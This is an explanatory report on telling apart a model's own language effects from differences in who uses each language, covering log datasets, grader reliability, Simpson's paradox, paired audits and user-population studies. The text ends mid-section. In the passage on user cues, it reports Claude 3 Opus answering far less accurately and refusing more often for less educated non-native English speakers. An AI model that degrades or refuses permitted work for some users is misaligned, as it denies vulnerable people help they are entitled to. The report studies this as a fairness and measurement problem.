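# Separating model effects from user-population effects when an AI assistant behaves differently across languages

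## Two sources of a language difference in conversation logs

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, programs that learn to converse by training on very large amounts of text. The same model usually answers in every language, but its behavior appears to differ between them. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, a July 2026 comparison of twenty languages, found that Claude leaned furthest toward warmth in Hindi and Arabic and furthest toward rigor in English and Russian.

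A language difference in conversation logs can have two sources. The *model effect* is the change in a fixed model's behavior when the same request arrives in another language. The *user-population effect* is the part of a language difference that arises because users of each language send different requests or write them differently. For example, the people who write to an assistant in Hindi are mostly not the people who write to it in Russian, and they may want different things from it. The assistant's behavior could then differ between the two languages even if it would respond to the same request in the same way in both. Anthropic adjusted statistically for differences between users, but it is hard to know how far to trust such an adjustment because records of real use mix the two effects.

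### What a deployment log holds

A deployment log records real users' conversations with an assistant in service. The best-known public log is *WildChat*, which Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) released with one million ChatGPT conversations. It includes the time of each conversation, the user's state and country, and a hashed IP address, which is a scrambled network address that helps researchers link one user's conversations without learning who the user is. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) uses a later, larger release covering April 2023 to July 2025. It reports that people agreed to let the collectors keep their transcripts in return for free access to a chatbot. Each record also includes the model, the number of turns and a detected language.

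*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) covers a million conversations with 25 models in more than 150 languages, but each record holds only an ID, the model's name, the text, a language tag and a content-moderation tag. Without a user identifier, nobody can tell whether a hundred conversations in Portuguese came from a hundred people or from one. In *RAW*, a study of how users react to model refusals, Kireyev (2026) points out that the log also omits the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words. Visitors to the LMSYS site could change this setting. If users of one language changed it more often, the model would seem to behave differently in that language.

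The language tag can also mislead. In *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, software inferred it from the text, so it describes the conversation and not the person. Ma and colleagues studied 37,845 Australian conversations in 65 languages, with English at 60.7% and Persian next at 11.3%, and found that translation was the most common type of request. A translation request may well contain two languages, and a Persian speaker in Sydney may write in English. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* instead assigns each user the language in which they write the plurality of their messages, so a bilingual person counts under one language. "Hindi users" can therefore mean somewhat different groups in different studies.

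Companies hold far bigger logs, which outsiders cannot read and which the companies' own researchers often see only as labels assigned by software. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, classified a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations with an automated pipeline. OpenAI says that its published usage data also comes from classifiers, which ran on messages already stripped of identifying details, and that no researcher looked at the raw text.

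### How a conversation becomes a label

The labels mostly come from a *grader*, a language model that researchers use to label or score another model's responses. Researchers write instructions that define the categories, ask the grader which one fits each conversation in the sample, and count the results. A statement such as "the assistant is warm in 52% of conversations in language A" means that the grader labeled 52% of the sampled conversations in that language "warm".

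Kireyev had a grader mark the assistant's first reply as a refusal or not, at a cost of about 30 cents per thousand conversations. A second grader agreed on 89% of the replies that both graded. That is decent agreement, but the label for roughly one reply in nine depended on the grader. Definitions also vary. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) sorted Claude's responses on a scale from strong support of the user's values to strong resistance. Its "strong resistance" category includes both refusing a request and actively promoting opposing values, so a resistance rate from that study is not the same quantity as Kireyev's refusal rate.

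Other labels describe the request. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) introduced Clio, Anthropic's log-analysis tool, which gives each conversation a set of "facets". Ordinary code computes some of these, such as the number of turns, and a model supplies others, such as the topic. To test the tool, they generated 19,476 artificial chats in several languages with known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. They report that accuracy stayed high across languages, but warn that the model can misread slang or miss sarcasm.

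Checks against human judgment are usually encouraging. Human reviewers found that the values Huang and colleagues extracted matched the conversations 98.8% of the time. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) graded 1.5 million Claude conversations, on a scale from none to severe, for the potential to leave users with distorted beliefs or to take over their judgments and decisions. More than 95% of the grades fell within one step of a human's, though that is a loose standard on a four-step scale. High average agreement also doesn't show whether errors are spread evenly across languages, which matters most when comparing them. If a grader scored one language's ordinary courtesies as warmth, it would produce a gap that came from neither the model nor its users. Topic is also easier to judge than warmth, so Clio's good results in several languages may not carry over to grading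 warmth.

### One gap, two explanations

Suppose, though, that the grader is perfect. Take an assistant that people use for just two things, feedback on their work and emotional support. It gives a warm answer to 40% of requests for feedback and 80% of requests for support, whatever the language. In language A, 70% of requests ask for feedback and 30% for support. In language B it is the other way round. The overall rates of warm answers are then:

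- Language A: 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 80% = 52%
- Language B: 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 80% = 68%

An analyst who counts labels finds a gap of 16 points, even though the model effect is exactly zero. With ten million conversations, the analyst could estimate the 52 and the 68 more precisely but would still be wrong about the cause of the gap.

The whole gap comes from the *request mix*, the distribution of requests being averaged. The kind of request is a *confounder* here, meaning a feature that both differs between the groups being compared and affects the outcome. If B's users wrote more often on Tuesdays but the model was equally warm every day, the day of the week would not bias the comparison.

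The mix of requests can have a large effect on measured rates. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for harm of the kind they were measuring in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those on software development. Moving ten percentage points of traffic from software to relationships would by itself raise the overall rate by about 0.7 points. The mix also changes over time. In the Australian conversations, Ma and colleagues found that self-expression (such as chitchat, role play and talk about relationships) generally made up less than 10% of requests through most of 2023 and 2024, but 60% in June 2025. A comparison between two languages could change a great deal over such a period with no change in the model, and two logs from the same period could give different results because they recorded different groups of users. Tamkin and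 colleagues found that topics vary with language, with elder care more common in Japanese and Chinese conversations than in those in other languages.

A confounder can also be much finer than topic. Huang and colleagues found that Claude often mirrors users, for instance by answering an appeal to authenticity with authenticity of its own. Two groups could ask for feedback in the same proportion of conversations and still get responses that differ in warmth, because one group writes more warmly. The user-population effect therefore covers how people write as well as what they ask for.

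The same arithmetic can hide a real model effect, for example when the two request mixes stay as they are and the model's behavior changes only in B, by the same amount for both kinds of request.

| Model's behavior in B | Feedback, A / B | Support, A / B | All requests, A / B | Gap in the log (B minus A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in A | 40% / 40% | 80% / 80% | 52% / 68% | +16 points |
| 10 points warmer | 40% / 50% | 80% / 90% | 52% / 78% | +26 points |
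| 10 points less warm | 40% / 30% | 80% / 70% | 52% / 58% | +6 points |
| 16 points less warm | 40% / 24% | 80% / 64% | 52% / 52% | 0 |

In the last row, overall warmth in the log is the same for A and B, even though every user of B gets a less warm assistant than a user of A with the same kind of request. In the row above it, the model is less warm in B for both feedback and support, yet warmer in B overall. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025), a test of how well language models handle statistical traps, uses the example of a drug that looks beneficial across all patients but is harmful within each age group.

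*Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) reports a similar case in language models. It examines whether training a model to be fairer on one attribute makes it less fair on others. The researchers found no such harm when they pooled all the test questions, but when they separated the questions by context, they found significant worsening on ambiguous questions about physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability. So a log with no gap between languages is weak evidence that the model treats them alike.

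### The missing half of the comparison

The analyst wants to know how the model would have answered a request in language A if it had been made in language B. That answer is a *counterfactual*, the outcome under a condition that did not occur. The log does not contain it, because each request arrived once, in one language.

Researchers can never recover a counterfactual for a human subject, but they can come close with a language model. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026), which deals with users who choose their own model, treats many language models as stateless, meaning that the output depends on the input and internal randomness, not on who is asking. A tester can therefore write the request in the second language and send it. An assistant that remembers earlier chats is not stateless unless the tester switches the memory off or copies it too. Kireyev found identical prompts in the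 logs that a model refused on one occasion and answered on another, so the tester needs to estimate a rate over many answers instead of relying on one.

### Why the distinction matters

If the model itself is colder or refuses more often when a request is in Hindi, the developer can change the training data or test more thoroughly in Hindi before release. If Hindi speakers simply ask for different things, there may be nothing to fix. Anthropic similarly describes measuring language differences as a first step toward deciding which are "reasonable variation" and which call for changes in training. Even a model effect isn't necessarily a fault, since languages have their own norms of politeness and a good assistant might follow them.

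Mistaking one source for the other can do damage. Suppose a developer sees the 52% and the 68%, takes the gap for a bias, and trains the model to be less warm in B until the totals match. If warmth falls equally across requests, the result is the last row of the table. The assistant treated both languages alike before the change, and now it is worse for B's users, but the problem appears to be fixed because the totals match.

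A population effect is still worth knowing about. If B's users seek emotional support from the assistant far more than A's do, any weakness in how it handles distress will mostly affect them, which is a reason to test support conversations in B with special care.

Model effects and user effects are hard to separate in practice. Sharma and colleagues expect rates of potential for harm to differ between companies' assistants through both "model-driven and user-driven effects", and they had difficulty separating these effects when they compared conversations over time. In conversations that users had rated, potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Risky topics made up a growing share of the sample, which would explain some of the rise, but the rates within those topics also rose, so topic mix could not explain all of it. They could not determine what caused the rest. New models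 had come out, users may have become more willing to confide, and a different set of people may have been leaving ratings.

### Adjustment and paired audits

Users in conversation logs are not randomly assigned a language, so researchers use either adjustment or paired audits to make a fair comparison. Adjustment compares similar logged conversations across languages, or reweights the conversations so that each language has the same mix of requests. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026), a study of how users respond when a model asks them questions, matched conversations on model family and topic, then on features such as length, and still described its results as "adjusted associations, not causal effects". In a paired audit, the investigator writes the same request in two languages, sends both and compares the answers. *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* (Baluta,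 2026) tested Claude this way in six languages, holding the meaning of the input constant. The design comes from research on discrimination, where investigators send out pairs of applications that differ in only one feature. Adjustment uses requests that people really sent, but it can correct only for characteristics that were recorded. An audit controls the request, but the investigator has to decide which requests to send.

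## What it means for language to affect the model

Before researchers can measure the model effect, they have to decide which requests to average over and what must stay fixed for requests in two languages to count as the same. The usual tool is the potential outcomes framework from statistics, which defines the causal effect of a treatment on a unit as the difference between the unit's outcome under that treatment and its outcome under another. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) sets out this framework before criticizing how researchers apply it to race. Here the unit is a request put to a fixed model, and the treatment is the language of the request.

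### The effect at a given request mix

Let Y(r, l) be the model's response to request r in language l, scored as a number. For warmth, Y is the share of warm answers a tester would get by sending the request many times. Holding the model fixed means using the same version, settings, and standing instructions from the company that runs it. The request r covers everything except the language, including tone, because if r were only the topic, a difference in how people write would count as an effect of the model.

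For a single request, the effect of moving from language A to language B is Y(r, B) − Y(r, A). The *estimand*, the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate, is usually an average of these differences over a request mix P:

Model effect at P = average over P of [Y(r, B) − Y(r, A)]

To connect this to a log, write M(P, l) for the average of Y(r, l) over P, and let P_A and P_B be the requests that users of A and B send. The raw gap in the log is M(P_B, B) − M(P_A, A). Both the language and the requests differ between these two terms. Adding and subtracting M(P_B, A), the average the model would have produced if B's requests had arrived in A, separates them:

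Raw gap = [M(P_B, B) − M(P_B, A)] + [M(P_B, A) − M(P_A, A)]

The first bracket is the model effect for B's mix of requests. The second is the user-population effect, the difference between the two mixes when the model answers both in A. Every term except M(P_B, A) can be computed from the log. Adjustment estimates that term from A's logged requests, and an audit can measure it by translating B's requests into A and sending them to the model.

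The identity holds by arithmetic as long as each of B's requests could also be made in A. A request to check the spelling of a Hindi letter has no English counterpart, so Y(r, A) is undefined for it. A study has to exclude such requests and report the exclusion.

One could equally add and subtract M(P_A, B), which would give a different split. In the earlier example, the assistant gives warm answers to 40% of feedback requests and 80% of support requests in A, and feedback makes up 70% of requests in A and 30% in B. If the rate of warm answers in B is 20 percentage points higher for feedback and 10 points lower for support, then 52% of the logged answers are warm in A and 67% in B.

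| Mix used for the model effect | Model effect | User-population effect | Raw gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's requests | −1 point | +16 points (both mixes answered in A) | +15 points |
| A's requests | +11 points | +4 points (both mixes answered in B) | +15 points |

So the same model is slightly less warm in B on one mix and clearly warmer on the other, and both figures are correct. A developer who wants to know what B's users gain or lose through their language should average over B's requests. The average over A's requests shows what A's users would find if they switched to B. The choice of mix matters unless the average effect is the same in both, as it is when language shifts every answer equally. A statement such as "the model is warmer in Hindi" is therefore incomplete without a description of the requests.

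### Prompt language and answer language

Switching languages usually changes two things at once, because a user who asks in Norwegian normally gets an answer in Norwegian. The model may behave differently because it is reading Norwegian or because it is writing it. Nguyen, Tieu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation*, tried to separate the two. They put 68 questions on ethics, culture, health and social life to five models, now all superseded, in every combination of question language and answer language. After they dropped three cases in which a content filter had blocked an answer, 337 answers remained in each of the four conditions. The average lengths, in words, were:

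| | Answer in English | Answer in Norwegian |
|---|---|---|
| Question in English | 427.8 | 203.8 |
| Question in Norwegian | 268.2 | 344.6 |

A user who switches from English to Norwegian moves from the top left cell of the table to the bottom right and gets answers about 83 words shorter. How much of that difference comes from the question's language and how much from the answer's depends on which is changed first. Changing the question's language first shortens answers by 160 words, and then changing the answer's language lengthens them by 76. In the other order, changing the answer's language shortens answers by 224 words, and changing the question's language then lengthens them by 141. A Norwegian question therefore shortens answers in English and lengthens answers in Norwegian, which statisticians call an interaction.

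The instructions may have produced much of the interaction. In the two mixed conditions, the prompt opened with a command to answer in the other language, while the matched conditions had no such command. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this but did not test the command separately. If it shortened answers by about 150 words in both mixed conditions, it would account for the whole interaction. Answering in Norwegian would then shorten answers by about 74 words, and asking in Norwegian by about 10. A cleaner experiment would name the answer language in all four conditions.

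Even the overall effect on length depends on whether it is measured in words or tokens, the fragments of text that models process. Norwegian writes compounds as single words, so it needs fewer words to say the same thing. Counted in tokens, the all-Norwegian answers were 31% longer than the all-English ones. A cap on answer length also complicates the comparison, since 58 of the 110 answers that seemed to break off early were in the all-Norwegian condition. The effect also varied greatly between models. When the question was in English, asking for a Norwegian answer shortened the average answer by about 45 words for Claude 3.5 Haiku and about 385 for GPT-4o.

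The three dropped cases all involved the question of whether it is ethical to genetically modify humans. Three models' filters blocked this question only in Norwegian. Leaving it out makes the lengths comparable, but it also removes an effect of language from the data.

In ordinary use, the language of the answer depends partly on the model. Kim, Li Chen and Sotnikova (2026), in *Query-Following vs Context-Anchoring*, translated 182 English conversations into four languages and changed the language of the user's last message. When the user switched from English to another language, the five models answered in the new language 88–99% of the time. When the user switched from another language to English, GPT-5 answered in English 95.1% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 only 7.7%. Telling the models to use the language of the latest message made almost no difference.

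The answer language is a *post-treatment variable*, meaning that the prompt's language, the cause under study, may affect it. A study that discards answers in the "wrong" language no longer measures the total effect of the prompt's language, because it keeps only the cases where the model answered in the expected language. Researchers should state whether they scored answers in whatever language the model used, which captures what users get, or fixed the answer language in advance, which helps a developer find where a difference comes from.

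### What the model infers about the user

A model may also respond to what the language suggests about the person asking. Nguyen and colleagues give an example in which Claude 3.5 Haiku received the same English question about infant formula twice, with no country mentioned. When it answered in English, it recommended brands sold in the United States, such as Similac and Enfamil. When told to answer in Norwegian, it listed "recommended brands in Norway". This is only one pair of answers, but it shows how a model can treat language as a sign of where the person is.

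Other studies vary the cues directly. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2026) put a short biography of the user before multiple-choice questions and varied the user's education, country and command of English. With no biography, Claude 3 Opus answered 95.6% of the science questions correctly. It scored 94.8% when the biography described a highly educated Iranian and 69.3% when it described a less educated Iranian. Claude 3 Opus also refused to answer almost 11% of the time for less educated users who were not native English speakers, compared with 3.6% with no biography. GPT-4 showed no significant differences in the same comparison of education and country. All these models date from 2024, so the figures may not describe current ones.

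Cues can also be subtler than a biography. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into names and other surface markers, writing style and dialect, and identities that users state outright. The researchers tested names by sending requests for advice in Spanish under 118 Chilean names, some of which suggested high or low social status. Most differences were small and not significant. On employment, though, GPT-4o mini wrote more positively to users with high-status names. An older Qwen model did the reverse, and a newer one showed no significant difference in tone. The researchers only partly corrected for multiple comparisons, so the employment result is suggestive at best.

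Choosing a language is closest to their category of style and dialect, but neither experiment varied the language of the request. The experiments show that models can treat users differently because of such cues, and that the size and even the direction of the difference depend on the model, but not how much of any gap between, say, Hindi and English arises this way. A tester could check this by stating the user's country in both versions of a request. If the gap shrinks, the model had probably been guessing the country from the language.

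### Whether anyone can vary language alone

All of this assumes that a tester can change the language of a request without changing anything else. Scholars of discrimination have long argued over the same assumption about race. Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, propose treating race as a collection of elements, some of which an experimenter can change, such as a name or a dialect. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, also sees race as made up of many things, but argues that it therefore cannot serve as an isolated treatment. Neither work is about language, but her argument applies to it fairly well.

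She begins with the definition of a causal effect, which compares the same unit under two treatments. The treatment must therefore change without altering the unit in other ways that matter. This requirement applies to language because Y(r, A) and Y(r, B) use the same r.

Her second premise is that race fails this condition. In a 1984 television sketch, the comedian Eddie Murphy made himself up as a white man to see how New York would treat him. If Murphy had actually been white, he would have differed in more than skin color, because growing up Black in the United States shaped his education, speech and humor. The objection also succeeds for language if the unit is the user, because someone who had grown up writing English instead of Hindi would probably have had different schooling and different things to ask about.

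The third premise is that race consists of social meanings, rather than being an attribute that happens to carry them. Without those meanings, only physical traits with as little social significance as freckles would remain. The premise is only partly true of language. One can describe Hindi's grammar and vocabulary without mentioning who speaks it. But a language model learned its Hindi from text that particular people wrote about particular places, and no tester can remove the associations with those people and places from a prompt.

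On this view, making two cases equal in one respect makes them unequal in another. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann imagine a prosecutor reading about two people, one Black and one white, both arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. The prosecutor expects that location for the Black person but not for the white one. The same thing can happen with languages. "I live in Boston" is unremarkable in English, but in Hindi it suggests that the writer is an immigrant. Two requests with the same content can therefore give a reader different impressions of who wrote them.

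The standard reply is to change the unit of study from the person who has a trait to the person who perceives it. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, propose studying the effects of perceived traits instead of actual ones. An employer who reads a résumé under a different name receives a different treatment, though no applicant has changed race. The treatment begins when the employer sees the name, so everything earlier is background that it could not have altered. The blog post *Causation and Manipulation, V* cautions that the approach works only where one can identify a specific actor whose behavior is in question. A language model meets that condition unusually well, because a tester can know which words it received and when.

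Kohler-Hausmann answers that the same problem arises in the decision-maker's mind, which perceives the whole bundle of meanings and never race in isolation. She also reports Sen and Wasow's refinement that experimenters control the signal they send but not what anyone perceives. This refinement helps with language because Y(r, l) is defined by the text the tester sends, so nobody has to assume that the model represents "a Hindi speaker" as a single, clear concept.

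The philosopher Naftali Weinberger defends audits on similar grounds in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (2023), using Kohler-Hausmann's example of a society in which ordinary people step off the sidewalk for Royals, who wear purple capes. Putting a cape on a commoner would not explain why Royals have privileges, but it would be a good test of whether people on the sidewalk treat the two groups differently. An experiment can therefore detect the effect of a category even if the category is socially constructed. Language differs from the cape, which matters only as a sign of rank, because it is also the medium in which the model works. If a model was trained on little Hindi, its answers in Hindi may be worse for reasons unrelated to who it infers the user is.

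The objection rules out any claim to have measured the effect of language alone, apart from its associations. It does not rule out measuring a more modest effect, that of sending a model text in B instead of equivalent text in A, with whatever associations come along. The tester has to specify which version of the text is sent, because the model may answer a Hindi request in Devanagari script and formal vocabulary differently from one in Latin letters and slang. Y(r, Hindi) must therefore be defined for a stated version or as an average over several.

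The identity above involves a thought experiment in which users of one language send the requests of another. If the model is fixed and has no memory of other conversations, its answer to a request does not depend on how many other people send it, so changing the mix of requests leaves every Y(r, l) unchanged. In this respect, language models are easier to study than societies. The epidemiologists Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson propose asking what health gap would remain if Black Americans had the same distribution of income and neighborhoods as white Americans. Kohler-Hausmann replies that race might not affect health in the same way in such a different world.

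### Three hard cases

The definition is harder to apply to questions about local law, because the right answer depends on which country's law applies, and the user may not have said. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven models 60 short prompts in English and Chinese on subjects such as legal protections against discrimination, without naming a country. When they told the models to give only one answer, 74.5% of the responses to English prompts used US rules and 53.3% of those to Chinese prompts used China's. All seven models leaned the same way, with or without that instruction. Wang and Suresh don't claim that language alone caused the difference, because the translated prompts also differ in wording and companies may add hidden instructions or adjustments for particular regions.

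Under the definition above, this is still a model effect, or strictly an effect of the product as users meet it, as long as the two versions are equivalent. It combines the effect of the prompt's language with that of the assistant's guess about the user's country. Adding "in Canada" to both versions would remove most of the guesswork, but it would also make the Chinese version sound like a question from an immigrant or a visitor. The estimand would change from how the assistant fills in a missing country to how it treats people whose country it knows. Greiner and Rubin's approach can handle either estimand, provided the study doesn't present one as the other.

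Grammatical gender is harder, because the languages prevent an exact match. An English user can write "I quit my job yesterday" without revealing their gender. In Russian, the past-tense verb has one form for a man and another for a woman, so the tester must pick one or rewrite the sentence to avoid the choice. Which form the tester picks could affect the model's answers. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues changed only the name in a biography from a man's to a woman's, Claude 3 Opus answered fewer questions correctly on a test of common misconceptions.

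Adding "I am a woman" to the English version would supply the missing fact but also draw attention to something that Russian conveys in passing. It seems better to send both the masculine and feminine Russian forms and report how the answer to each compares with the English one. The difference between the two Russian answers then measures the effect of gender with no translation involved. Whether that effect also belongs in the model effect depends on the purpose of the study. A Russian-speaking woman who switches from English can hardly avoid revealing her gender, so for her it is part of the effect of switching. For a developer who wants to know whether the model handles Russian well, it is a separate problem. The objection is right that changing the language here also changes what the model is told about the user, though the tester can still vary the stated gender and measure its effect.

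Polite forms complicate this further because the user chooses them. A German speaker must address the assistant with either the familiar *du* or the formal *Sie*, and Japanese verb endings mark levels of politeness throughout a conversation. English has no direct equivalent. The language requires the choice, but how often people choose each form depends on the users, so it belongs in the request mix. If German users mostly wrote *du* and the model matched their informality, a study that translated everything with *Sie* would average over requests that those users rarely send. Whoever writes the prompts can decide how to match politeness in translation. The definition requires only that r record the level of politeness, so that the study doesn't attribute the users' choice to the model.

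A model replying in German also often has to choose between *du* and *Sie*, and no experimental design can make its German as neutral about formality as English "you". Some differences between languages would therefore remain even if the model treated all its users with the same goodwill.

### Which differences are legitimate adaptation

Deciding that a model effect is a fault requires a further judgment. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that researchers make this judgment earlier than most admit, when they choose which features to hold equal. For example, a researcher who states the country in every prompt has already decided that the model's guesses about location should not count against it, or should count separately. Abeliuk and colleagues say that distinguishing bias from appropriate adaptation is an unsolved problem in their field, and warn that forcing equal responses could remove sensitivity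 to context that users need.

Some cases are nevertheless fairly clear. Parents in Norway need to know which infant formula they can buy there, and a German answer that addresses the reader has to use either the formal or the informal "you". A science question, however, has the same correct answer whoever asks it, so a fall in accuracy from 95.6% to 69.3% can't be an adaptation to the user's needs. There is also no obvious reason to block a question about the ethics of genetic modification only in Norwegian.

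Local law falls between these, and it matters how reliably the assistant can guess the user's country from their language and whether the user can see that guess. Norwegian is good evidence that someone lives in Norway, while English or Spanish is poor evidence of any one country. Wang and Suresh point out that immigrants and international students often use the language they find most comfortable to ask about the rules where they now live. They recommend that the assistant ask for the user's location or state which country its answer covers. An assistant that did this could still mention China first when someone writes in Chinese, but a user in Germany would notice the mistake before acting on it.

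Warmth is harder to judge because there is no correct answer to compare against. A more formal reply in Japanese may be what a Japanese user expects, or the user may find it stiff and dislike it. Paired prompts can show that the difference exists, but we need evidence about what users of that language want to decide whether it serves them.

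## How users differ from one language to another

The user-population effect, M(P_B, A) − M(P_A, A) in the notation above, depends only on how the request mixes P_A and P_B differ. Users of two languages may ask for different things, have different amounts of experience, or write in different tones or at different lengths. The mixes also depend on whose conversations were recorded, because they describe only those users.

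Users of different languages may choose different models or subscriptions. If most users of B have a free plan with a smaller model while users of A pay for a larger one, the gap in the log reflects a difference in models as well as languages. This difference comes from the users, but it belongs to neither part of the identity because the definition holds the model fixed. An analyst has to compare the languages within one model before splitting the gap.

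### Language, country and native speaker

"Hindi users" could mean people who write to the assistant in Hindi, people who live in India, or people whose main language is Hindi. These groups overlap less than one might expect. For *RealityTest* (2026), a project on whether chatbots admit to being AI, UK government researchers recruited fluent speakers of five languages through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. They kept 784 people after quality checks:

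| Language group | People | It is their main language | They mainly use AI in it | Most common country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 197 | 76% | 96% | South Africa (39%) |
| Spanish | 152 | 85% | 64% | Spain (61%) |
| French | 142 | 64% | 50% | France (51%) |
| Mandarin | 142 | 49% | 30% | Canada (30%) |
| Hindi | 151 | 86% | 13% | India (84%) |

Only 20 of the 151 people in the Hindi group (13%) mainly used AI in Hindi, and most of those whose main language was Hindi used AI in English. In a log, most of these Hindi speakers would count as English users. The Hindi conversations would come from a small minority, who may differ from the others in schooling, age or purpose. The 13% is not an estimate for India as a whole, because the participants were active internet users and 91% of the Hindi group used AI every day.

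Country is also a poor substitute for language. Nearly 40% of the Australian conversations in WildChat are in languages other than English. Yoruba accounts for 3.1%, or roughly 1,200 conversations, which a few heavy users could have produced. The country label comes from the user's network connection, and Ma and colleagues found that only 1,288 conversations, about 3%, clearly referred to anything Australian.

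### Similar categories, different requests

Some evidence suggests that people want much the same things in every language. In *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to categorize 10,000 instructions in each of six languages (English, Chinese, French, German, Spanish and Russian). The instructions came from WildChat and Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare models. Writing made up 30–45% of instructions in every language, and mathematics 3–7%. Translation made up 5–6% in every language except English, where it was absent. The researchers conclude that users share interests despite speaking different languages.

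Even so, differences that look minor in such a comparison can produce a noticeable gap in behavior. Programming made up 17% of the Russian instructions and 6% of the German ones. Suppose an assistant gives warm answers to 10% of programming requests and 60% of everything else, in both languages. The share of warm answers would then be 5.5 percentage points higher in German than in Russian, solely because German users ask about programming less often. Wu and colleagues also caution that people mainly use the two sites for research, so the instructions may not reflect the interests of the general public. If the sites attract similar enthusiasts in every language, the comparison will understate how much users differ between languages.

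Broad categories can also hide differences within them. For *How People Use ChatGPT: Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 people in those countries for their complete ChatGPT histories, which contained 202,590 conversations. When they sorted the conversations into OpenAI's fixed list of 24 topics, the results were close to OpenAI's global figures. They then used software to group each country's conversations by meaning, without a preset list of topics. The software formed 500 small clusters per country and merged them into 36 to 53 topics.

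This second method found local uses that the fixed list had obscured. Translation between Urdu and English was the largest topic in Pakistan, at 7.2% of conversations, and current affairs was the second largest in Nigeria, at 7.0%. Self-reflection and emotional conversations made up 5.5% in Brazil but did not reach the top 15 in any other country. Religious questions were prominent only in Nigeria and Pakistan. OpenAI's category "Practical Guidance" covers questions about both symptoms and religious practice. Two groups could send the same share of Practical Guidance requests and still get answers that differ in warmth, because an assistant may well be gentler with a worried patient than with someone asking how to fix a bicycle.

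The study compares countries rather than languages, and its participants do paid online tasks, which probably inflates the share of topics such as earning money online. The software also grouped each country's conversations separately, so a topic may be missing from one country's list partly because the software divided the conversations differently there.

Tamkin and colleagues compared languages by setting each language's share of a topic against its share of all Claude conversations. Constellation Research's *Anthropic outlines most popular Claude use cases* lists some of the topics that stood out: economics, child health and environmental conservation in Spanish; crime and mystery fiction in Chinese; and anime and manga in Japanese. Anthropic concluded that usage "varies considerably across languages". But this measure doesn't show how large a topic is. Japanese could be three times as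 common in conversations about manga as it is overall, and manga could still be a tiny part of what people writing in Japanese ask about, so these findings are compatible with those of Wu and colleagues.

### Experience, tone and product

What users ask and how they ask it also vary with their experience. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024. People who used it on more days wrote more complex messages and brought it more complex and professional tasks. Learning explains little of this, because those who became heavy users behaved differently from the start. The differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large as the changes in individuals over time. The user population changed more than individuals did, because newcomers differed from earlier adopters.

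All these people used an English-language interface, so the results apply directly only to English. But if an assistant became popular later among speakers of one language, the log for that language would contain more late adopters, whose requests might stay different even after they gained experience.

*SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that the user's tone affects the chatbot's replies. It covers 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbots made public through shared links. On all five, conversations with more toxic user messages also had more toxic replies, with rank correlations between 0.45 and 0.66. Topic may account for part of this, since users who ask for violent scenes often get them. The correlations also don't show whether users of one language are ruder or warmer than users of another.

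People also bring different requests to different products. Yan and colleagues classified 63.3% of messages to Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, as seeking information, compared with 34.2% of messages to ChatGPT. Prompts in WildChat are on average about ten times as long as those in *Search Arena* (2025), a collection of conversations with models that can search the web. If speakers of one language mostly used a search product and speakers of another mostly used a general chatbot, a log that pooled the two products would show a difference between the languages that was due to the products.

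### Choosing a language for the topic

Many people can write to an assistant in more than one language, and their choice may depend on the subject. In *Beyond Bilingual*, Bush, Minnaar and colleagues (2026) studied 42 university students in Curaçao and Aruba, Caribbean islands where most people use Dutch, English, Spanish and the local Creole, Papiamentu (spelled Papiamento in Aruba). Each student had two five-minute conversations with a chatbot, the first about university life and careers and the second about local food and culture. The chatbot opened in English, but the researchers told students they could reply in any language and instructed the chatbot to answer in the language of the student's latest message.

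The table gives the average share of students' messages in each pair of languages. The p-values include the Holm correction, which makes tests stricter when researchers run several, so they are less likely to mistake a chance result for a real one.

| Students | Languages | University | Culture | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 42 | Dutch or English | 78.1% | 67.4% | 0.056 |
| All 42 | Creole or Spanish | 14.9% | 23.6% | 0.081 |
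| 18 who used GPT-5.5 | Dutch or English | 91.9% | 71.9% | 0.043 |
| 18 who used GPT-5.5 | Creole or Spanish | 2.8% | 22.4% | 0.043 |
| 24 who used Llama 4 Maverick | Dutch or English | 67.7% | 64.0% | 1.000 |
| 24 who used Llama 4 Maverick | Creole or Spanish | 23.9% | 24.5% | 1.000 |

In the full group, the students moved toward Creole and Spanish as predicted, but neither of the two tests planned in advance met the usual 0.05 threshold after correction. Both tests met it among the 18 students who used GPT-5.5, though the researchers had not planned to analyze the two chatbots separately. Each student used whichever model was available at that session rather than one assigned at random, so the difference between the groups could come from the models or from who attended.

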